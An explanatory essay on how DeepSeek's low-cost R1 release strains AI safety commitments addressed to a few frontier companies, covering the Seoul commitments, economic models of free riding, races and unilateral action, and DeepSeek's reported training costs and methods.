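# How new AI developers such as DeepSeek affect safety norms made for a few companies

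## Why were AI safety norms addressed to a few companies?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025), R1 matched or came close to o1, the best model of this type from the American company OpenAI, on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and claimed that the model it was built on had cost unusually little to train. A week later shares in Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies most AI developers, fell 17 percent in a day. Three other Chinese laboratories claimed in the same weeks that their own models equalled o1, according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS. Since July 2023 governments and companies had built international AI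 safety norms largely out of promises by a small group of firms. DeepSeek was outside that group, and its release raised the question of how much such promises achieve if other companies can build similar models.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, rather than only using or adapting them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and is a rough measure of a training run's size and cost. After training, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it filter requests and cut off abusers, or it can release open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify.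 People who modify the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards.

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group share and expect of one another, whether or not a law backs it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a single company. A company that breaks its promise risks its reputation, and perhaps stricter regulation later, but not a fine. Commitments are meant to grow into norms. If enough firms promise to test their models before release, a firm that skips the tests starts to look careless even if it never promised anything. The norms that R1 put in doubt were company-targeted, meaning they addressed named firms rather than states.

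### The few-developers assumption

Safety norms were addressed to a few companies in the belief that so few firms could build frontier models that an agreement among them would cover most of the danger. This few-developers assumption can be written as a four-step argument.

1. Training a frontier model is very expensive.
2. So only a few firms can do it.
3. Governments know who these firms are and can reach them.
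4. So promises by these firms cover most of the danger from frontier models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) made the fullest case for the first two steps. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as the earlier GPT-2, and Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold jump possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, open-source group or start-up could raise that much, so international governance could concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". Belfield compared AI with nuclear technology, where each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply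 chain have between one and three.

Belfield's argument assumes that more compute and data will keep producing better models. He acknowledged that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that pattern broke down, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge data centres less necessary. He also wanted governments to refuse advanced chips to any company that would not submit to oversight, which would give them leverage that voluntary promises lack. His numbers support the claim that few firms can reach the frontier, but they do not show that voluntary promises from those firms are enough.

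*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the third step most clearly. In it, Ball argues that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their work is "relatively legible to the law". A government can observe it without first hiring many inspectors. Ball wrote this after R1 came out (the paper cites DeepSeek's technical report), so he evidently did not think that one strong newcomer had refuted it. But his claim is modest. He expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months, and to spread to smaller actors whom the state can hardly observe. Oversight of the frontier then shows governments what many people will soon have and gives them some time to prepare, but it does not keep the capability in a few hands.

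British politicians held the same view of the industry. Computer Weekly reported that Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, found the same priority in the new government's legislative programme that July. It also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act has a far broader scope, so focusing on a few companies was a choice.

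The last step of this argument is the weakest. Even if only a few firms can train frontier models and governments know all of them, the firms' promises cover most of the danger only if the firms keep them and the danger stays with those firms. The falling costs that Ball describes weaken the second condition within about a year of a model's release. Open weights weaken it immediately, because anyone can get a copy without having promised anything.

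Another reason to start with the leading firms holds even if other developers matter too. Frontier developers tend to lead the industry in market share and resources as well as in capabilities, so Ball expects their practices to become a benchmark for everyone else. When DeepSeek builds a comparable model outside the agreement, the agreement immediately covers less of the danger, but the leaders' practices remain a benchmark for as long as newcomers copy them, which can be checked.

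### From the White House to Seoul

The first set of promises came from the United States, where President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The companies would have insiders and outside experts test their systems before release, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises concerned labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what each system can and cannot do, research on social risks, and work on problems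 such as cancer and climate change.

All seven companies were American, though the White House had consulted twenty other governments about the text, including the UK and South Korea but not China. The administration presented the agreement as a complement to the AI safety summit that the UK was about to host. Two months later, eight more firms joined. McKay's *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of these sold software or chips and had no frontier model, so the additional signatories did not necessarily bring more of frontier AI development under the agreement.

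Five days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. They opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later.

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a company that only matched the leader would not qualify. The Forum has since deliberately broadened the definition to bring in more participants. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, a model now has to outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer some months behind the leaders can qualify. DeepSeek's R1 probably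 would have qualified, since it rivalled a model that OpenAI had first shown only four months earlier. DeepSeek would still have had to meet the other conditions and want to join.

Not everyone saw the Forum as a safety body. Confino (2023) described it as a trade organisation of four leading developers that wanted to help write the rules, and suggested it may be "the first true AI lobby". The Forum says on its website that it does not lobby. That suspicion is still hard to dismiss, because the firms that write down good practice also sell the product. The small membership strengthens the suspicion, since a standard written by fewer firms can more easily come to resemble what those firms were already doing.

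In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 governments present, including China's, signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of AI. Alongside the declaration, four major developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a state body that evaluates models, test their systems before release. By late April 2024 three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit*. This is a single early report, and setting up such access takes time. Still, most of the firms were late even though there were only four of them and the UK government knew them all well.

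### What the Seoul commitments ask for

The UK and South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, announced on its opening day, 21 May 2024, that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins with a list of current best practices that follows the White House promises almost item by item, from testing and information sharing to helping address the world's greatest challenges. The hosts added a procedure for severe risks.

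A signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models over their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the company's safeguards work. The company also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. It must explain how it chose them, give concrete examples, and monitor how close each model is to reaching them. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. That wording is from the version of its policy quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

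The company then describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no measure is sufficient, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory was to publish all of this as a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

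That last-resort promise is the strongest in the document, but each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The Seoul commitments therefore standardise how companies make decisions, but two signatories could comply fully and still stop at very different levels of risk. Signatories may also revise their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons, and may withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree.

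The commitments also apply only to frontier models, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They bind only the companies that signed, so a company that reaches the frontier without signing has no obligations under them. A signatory also has no obligations for a model that has fallen behind the frontier, even if that model can do things that caused widespread concern a year earlier. The security clauses cover only "unreleased" weights, so they stop applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights.

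### Who signed

Nine of the original sixteen companies were American. Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, when MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government had updated its list.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
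| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The number of signatories has stayed at twenty. METR gave the same number in December 2025, and the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later change to the list in June 2026. By METR's December count, twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of those twelve, so the strongest Seoul promise had become company policy at fewer than half of the signatories.

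The list of signatories never matched the set of frontier developers. It included Nvidia, which is mainly a chip designer, and Samsung, whose published framework deals with AI that runs on its devices, as METR noted in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It left out Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) placed at or close to the frontier by the end of 2024. These mismatches don't refute the assumption that only a few firms can build frontier models. But if the benefit is supposed to come from covering frontier developers, the absence of those four matters far more than a dozen extra signatures from firms behind the frontier.

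### Why the UK and South Korea could convene them

Neither host government had much direct power over the companies it invited. Two of the sixteen were based in South Korea and none in the UK, although Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British or Korean law could apply to an American developer only through its business in those countries. An effective treaty would have needed the US and China, which had made little progress towards a bilateral agreement on frontier AI. According to Singer, the UK and South Korea therefore sought consensus among the developers themselves.

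Having only a small number of firms to deal with helps a middle-sized state. A voluntary text needs only the consent of those taking part, and a dozen or so companies can meet together. The host chooses whom to invite, circulates a draft, and sets a date by which everyone must have something to announce. The French summit then provided a second deadline, by which each signatory had to publish a framework or be seen to arrive without one. Much of the content was ready because the White House had already negotiated the best-practice list with most of the large American firms. London and Seoul added an audience beyond the United States and the procedure for thresholds.

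Norms for companies could also gain a Chinese signatory when an agreement between governments did not. A Chinese company accepted the commitments for firms on the first day of the Seoul summit. The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed a ministerial statement on severe AI risks without China, as the law firm Freshfields recorded in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. This is limited evidence that Chinese companies were easier to bring in than China's government, which had signed the Bletchley declaration six months earlier.

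The hosts presented the commitments as a beginning. In the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described them as a precedent for global standards, and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said he expected them to become best practice across the industry. Both relied on the benchmark argument, that companies that hadn't signed would eventually follow those that had. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same release but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

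A convener cannot force a company to sign. Singer reports that the organisers approached other Chinese developers before the summit, once they saw how much an agreement would leave out without them, but of these only Zhipu signed.

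## Why might a norm be harder to keep among many developers?

A developer that stays outside the Seoul commitments can still benefit from them. If the signatories' tests prevent an accident that would have turned the public against AI, every AI company gains, including those that tested nothing. Economists call this free riding, and many expect it to get worse as a group grows. Several formal models suggest how much worse, but in most of them the number of companies matters only in combination with another factor, such as how much the companies differ or how quickly they notice a broken promise.

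### Who pays for a shared good?

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) worked out when one member of a group would buy a collective good alone. Such a good benefits everyone in the group, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose the good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member's share of that value is F. That member gains F × V, so buying the good alone makes sense if F × V > C, or F > C/V.

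Suppose AI developers all want a reliable test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The test costs $20 million to develop and is worth $100 million to the developers together. A developer will pay for it alone if it receives more than a fifth of the benefit. With three equal developers, each receives a third, so any of them would pay. With ten, each receives $10 million, so none would pay for the test alone.

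Ten firms could still split the $20 million bill equally, but if one stopped paying, the others' shares would rise from $2 million to about $2.2 million. Olson argued that the others would notice and might stop paying too. A firm that foresaw this might keep paying or might not, and Olson thought the outcome in groups of this size was indeterminate. In a group so large that nobody would notice one missing payment, he expected no collective good unless someone forced members to pay or rewarded those who did. He added that a group can make its members more noticeable by publicising who has contributed. The Seoul commitments use this method by requiring each signatory to publish a safety framework.

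However, Olson's condition depends on the largest share of the benefit, not directly on the number of members. If one of twenty firms receives 30 percent of the benefit, it gains $30 million from a $20 million test and will pay for it even if the other nineteen contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The total benefit in the example is also fixed at $100 million, however many firms there are. If newcomers add benefits of their own without reducing anyone else's, the original firms have as much reason to pay as before.

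### Restraint that a rival can exploit

A promise to delay a release is harder to keep than a promise to help fund a test, because a company that breaks it may win customers from those that keep it. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, whose members hold prices high although each could take the market by charging slightly less. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, derives how patient the members have to be to keep prices high.

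Suppose n equal firms share a profit of π in each period, so that each earns π/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole π once. The others then give up their restraint, and from the next period nobody earns anything extra. The discount factor δ measures patience: a euro in the next period is worth δ euros now. A firm that keeps to the agreement for ever earns

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

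Cheating does not pay if this is at least π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three firms can keep the agreement if their discount rate is at most 50 percent per period (a discount factor of at least 0.67). The maximum rate falls to 11 percent for ten firms (a factor of 0.90) and about 5 percent for twenty (0.95).

A period in this model is the time the others take to notice the cheating and respond. If that takes a year, ten firms can keep the norm only if each discounts the future by no more than 11 percent a year, which is hard for a start-up that may run out of money before then. If it takes three months, the limit is 11 percent a quarter, or more than 50 percent a year. Quick detection can therefore make up for having more firms.

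The threat of entry can weaken restraint even before a newcomer arrives. In a version of the model with two established firms, an outsider may enter in any period and compete away that period's profit. If the chance of entry is one half, the two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep their agreement, the same as three firms with no threat of entry. They have less to lose from breaking the agreement because entry may eliminate the future profits it would bring.

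Strictly, the theory gives only a cut-off, above which an agreement can last and below which it cannot. The economist Lisa Bruttel found in an experiment that pairs of sellers were less likely to collude as the cut-off rose. This supports using the cut-off as a rough measure of how hard an agreement is to keep, although two sellers in an experiment are very different from twenty AI developers.

The number of firms matters less for a safety norm than for a cartel. In the cartel, the temptation to cheat grows with the number of firms because a firm that cheats captures the business of all the others. A developer that skips a month of testing will not capture the whole market. Suppose instead that each firm gains b per period from the norm and can gain an extra g, once, by breaking it. The condition for keeping the norm becomes δ ≥ g/(g + b), where δ is the discount factor. If g is twice b,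 the required discount factor is 0.67 whether there are three firms or twenty. The number of developers then matters only if more rivals make breaking the norm more profitable or the norm less valuable.

Olson drew a related distinction between exclusive and inclusive groups. Firms that want a higher price form an exclusive group. They would like fewer competitors, but they need almost all the remaining ones to cooperate, because a firm that doesn't will take sales from the others. The same firms form an inclusive group when they lobby for lower taxes. They welcome new members and can tolerate a few that don't help, because a free rider takes nothing from the rest.

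The Seoul commitments combine both types of aim. Sharing information about risks is mostly inclusive. The promise not to release a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce is closer to a cartel agreement, since customers may go to a competitor that does release one. Additional competitors therefore put the most pressure on the strongest promise in the text.

### One misjudgement among many

A developer may also release a dangerous model by honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the step is a good idea. Since one member is enough, the most optimistic judgement decides. If a release would be harmful and each of n developers has an independent probability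 p of thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with three developers, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues with larger errors of judgment, the risk reaches about 50 percent with four agents.

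The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. To see how much this matters, suppose that the developers all share a single judgement in half of cases and judge independently in the other half.

| Developers | Always independent | Shared judgement half the time | Always shared |
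|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

When developers judge similarly, their number has less effect on whether a norm holds, and it has none if they judge identically. But when their shared judgement is wrong, all the developers make the mistake at once.

The formula also gives every developer the same chance of error. If one of ten developers has a 50 percent chance of error instead of 5 percent, the overall risk rises from 40 to 68 percent, slightly more than if ten further careful developers had joined. Risk also accumulates in a small group when decisions recur. Three careful developers that each face ten such decisions have a 79 percent chance of at least one wrong release, so keeping the group small mainly delays a wrong release.

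A norm can counteract the curse by making each member hold back more than its own judgement suggests. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that a member with one other agent in the group should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by about half the typical error. With three others, the estimate should exceed zero by a full typical error. To follow this rule, a developer needs a reasonable idea of how many others could make the same release, which is harder to get when newcomers appear unexpectedly. Members can also agree to decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February. Such a moratorium works only if the people who could break it take part or defer to it.

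Holding back also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, so it is unclear whether history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, cites that concession to support its more favourable view of acting alone. The same arithmetic is also a reason not to require unanimous agreement. If twenty developers must all approve a beneficial safety rule, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it.

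### When the least careful developer sets the level

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the level of a public good is not always the sum of individual contributions. For a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides, as when a city wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

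AI safety is a weakest-link good when someone who wants to cause harm can choose among models. If nine developers train their models to refuse help with biological weapons and a tenth releases an equally capable model without that protection, the attacker uses the tenth. A new testing method is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory can invent it and the others can copy it. Between these are "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found that such goods are common in cooperation between countries. Protection against misuse would be a weaker-link good if the least protected model were too weak to help much, so that an attacker did better with a stronger model that had some safeguards.

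Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's distinction to computer systems that depend on many people's work. In the weakest-link case, nobody has a reason to do more than the least diligent member, because the extra effort achieves nothing. Reliability is determined by the member who finds effort most burdensome and gains least from it. As members who differ in these respects join, reliability falls, since each newcomer may be the least willing so far, but adding identical members doesn't change it.

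In a simple model, adding firms lowers reliability much more when their costs differ widely. Suppose a working system is worth 1 to every firm and its reliability is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort made by any firm. Each firm is willing to raise its effort until reliability reaches 1 minus its cost per unit of effort, so the firm with the highest cost sets the limit. If costs vary at random between 0 and 1, average reliability is 25 percent with three firms, 9 percent with ten and 5 percent with twenty. If costs vary only between 0 and 0.2, average reliability is 85, 82 and 81 percent for the same numbers of firms.

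Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported the least free riding for weakest-link goods, both in theory and in experiments. A member who slacks cannot rely on someone else to make up the difference. Varian found that when everyone chooses at once, the group may get stuck at a low level because each member expects little of the others. If one member moves first and the others can see what it does, they match it up to the highest level that the least willing member will accept. This is a reason for leading developers to publish their safety practices early, but it cannot bring in a newcomer that sees no benefit in safety. Varian considered a legal rule that would make such a member pay for a failure if its effort fell below a set standard of care.

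### More teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can get ahead by cutting back on safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. How much a team minds losing is called enmity, and it ranges from 0, where the team is just as happy if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

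The higher µ is, the less a team can make up for a lack of skill by being reckless. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which can close the largest possible gap between two teams if µ is 1, but only a fifth of it if µ is 5. The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with enmity set at 0.5, meaning that a team values a rival's success half as much as its own.

| Importance of capability (µ) | What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
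|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | Only their own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Only their own | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| 5 | Everyone's | 10% | 22% | 38% |

More teams usually mean more risk. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams cut back on safety in this situation, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With ten teams, however, the pressure to cut back is strong enough to affect even fairly capable teams, and the risk rises to 17 percent.

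The race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. When µ is 5, the race is most dangerous if every team knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. When µ is 1 and enmity is moderate, the race is slightly safer if every team knows everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

This need not contradict the cartel model, in which openness helps, because the two models concern different information. Restraint lasts longer if developers can see whether others keep their safety promises, but a race can become more dangerous if they can see how close the others are to winning. The Seoul commitments ask companies to monitor how near their models come to dangerous capabilities, so a company that reports this in detail may reveal both whether it is keeping its promises and how close it is to winning.

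Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner and no chance to punish a team afterwards. AI developers have so far released one system after another and watched how the others responded. The percentages also depend on µ and enmity, which nobody has measured for real companies, so they can show whether the risk rises or falls when a team joins, but not how likely a disaster is.

### Why a norm may survive newcomers

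A norm can last without everyone's cooperation if the group keeping it is large enough for its members to benefit. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used k for the smallest size at which a coalition's members are better off restraining themselves, even though everyone else carries on as before.

Suppose that by holding back, a developer loses 4 units and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. A single developer that holds back has a net loss of 3. If five hold back, each receives 5 and loses 4, so they are better off than if nobody had. If there are twenty developers, the fifteen outsiders do even better, since they receive 5 and lose nothing. The five may resent this, but if one of them leaves and the coalition collapses, that developer ends up with 0 instead of 1. Ten more outsiders would not change the calculation,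 so k, the smallest number of developers that gain by holding back together, remains five.

More outsiders matter if they take customers from the coalition. If losing those customers raises the cost of restraint from 4 to 6, k rises to seven. The calculation also assumes that each developer's restraint does some good by itself. That assumption fails for a pure weakest-link harm, where the least careful developer determines the outcome, so restraint by only five developers out of twenty would achieve nothing.

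New developers may also adopt the norm. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how this happens among states. In their "norm life cycle", committed advocates first persuade some states to adopt a standard. Once enough states have adopted it, roughly a third by their estimate, others follow in a "cascade", often without much pressure at home, because they want to be seen as legitimate members of international society. Eventually people take the norm for granted. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

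On this account, a larger group can strengthen a norm, because each newcomer that adopts it makes the remaining outsiders stand out more. In the cartel model, each newcomer instead adds to the temptation to cheat. The Seoul hosts were counting on newcomers to imitate the signatories.

The theory applies less easily to companies than to states. A state that wants recognition seeks it from other states, but an AI developer may care more about its customers, investors and home government, who may not ask about safety. Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states matter more than others because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For landmines, these included the countries that made the mines. For AI, the equivalent would be the developers at or near the frontier. Copying a safety document also takes less work than carrying out the tests it describes, so many more developers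 may copy the documents than the tests.

### What to measure

The first factor to consider is how many developers could cause a particular harm. These developers may include companies well behind the frontier. The count should also include companies likely to enter the field, because the prospect of their entry alone can weaken an agreement.

The effect of inequality among developers is harder to interpret, because different models lead to opposite conclusions. Olson argued that a dominant firm helps, since it may pay for a shared good by itself. Ivaldi and colleagues found that unequal firms have more trouble restraining themselves. In a market of two, a firm with a 10 percent share needs a discount factor of 0.90 to keep to an agreement, the same as each firm in a market of ten equal firms, because it can gain a lot by cheating and has little to lose. A newcomer with few customers is in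 that position. Large developers would therefore probably go on funding tests and research after newcomers arrive, while small ones would probably be the first to break a promise to delay a release.

Visibility is best measured by how long other developers take to find out that one of them has broken a promise. A published safety framework shortens that time only if outsiders can check what the company does. Published weights let anyone test the finished model, but they do not show which tests the developer ran before releasing it.

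How much harm one developer can cause by ignoring a norm depends on the danger, so each danger has to be assessed separately. If harm grows with the number of careless developers, a norm that nineteen out of twenty follow prevents most of it. But if an attacker needs only one capable, unprotected model, the same norm may prevent almost none, because the twentieth developer could supply that model.

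## How did DeepSeek and others approach the frontier at lower cost?

DeepSeek published the training cost of V3, the base model for R1, a month before it released R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million. This figure is plausible, but it covers only a small part of what DeepSeek spent. Taken as the whole cost, it seemed to refute the first step of the few-developers argument, that training a frontier model is very expensive.

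### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek spent almost all of the money, $5.328 million, on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a body of text. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 chips for just under two months. It spent another $238,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only $10,000 on turning it into an assistant.

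DeepSeek states in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips, for which DeepSeek assumed a rental price instead.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, tried to estimate the rest. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. The server figure alone is nearly 290 times the published cost of V3. But DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, which also uses them for trading. The $1.6 billion is therefore an outside estimate of the cost of servers used by two businesses.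 Treating it as the cost of V3 would be as misleading as treating V3's published $5.6 million as DeepSeek's total cost.

A company that wants to work out how to build a model like V3 needs a budget closer to the larger of the two figures, because most of its experiments will fail. Repeating the training run from DeepSeek's published description takes skilled engineers, two thousand chips for two months and perhaps a few attempts. The number of companies that could follow DeepSeek depends mainly on this much lower cost.

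Turning V3 into R1 cost even less. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. According to the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left the computing figures out of the paper's first version because they would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. The published figure counts against that suspicion, although it too covers only the final runs.

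### How the methods save money

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (weights), but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Many of its layers contain large numbers of small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Each of these layers also has one shared expert that processes every token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the compute it would if all 671 billion were used. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could probably match V3 with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

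With this method, the router can come to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its task. After each training step, DeepSeek instead lowers the routing scores of experts that received too many tokens and raises the scores of those that received too few.

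The number of parameters in use can also help check DeepSeek's reported cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3. To finish in the reported time, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of the H100's rated maximum at 16-bit precision. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the published figure does not imply that DeepSeek used unreported chips. V3 took about a sixth of the training compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which matters for laws that apply only above a set amount of compute.

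DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that had been usual. Shorter numbers take up half the memory and a chip can process more of them per second, but they are less precise, and rounding errors can build up and ruin a long training run. DeepSeek therefore kept longer numbers for the steps where errors do the most damage. It described V3 as the first proof that this works on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues report that leading American laboratories had trained in 8 bits for some time, in which case the technique only helped DeepSeek catch up. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that chips calculate while they wait for data from one another, which is especially useful with the H800's slow connections.

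R1 got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which a training process scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a simple program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the score as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

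For each problem, R1-Zero produced sixteen attempts, and the training method compared every attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If four of the sixteen attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the four correct attempts more likely. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

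Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. The process was so cheap because nobody had to write out worked solutions and DeepSeek needed no second large model to judge the reasoning. But no simple program can check whether an essay is good or advice is safe, so DeepSeek still trained separate models to score those.

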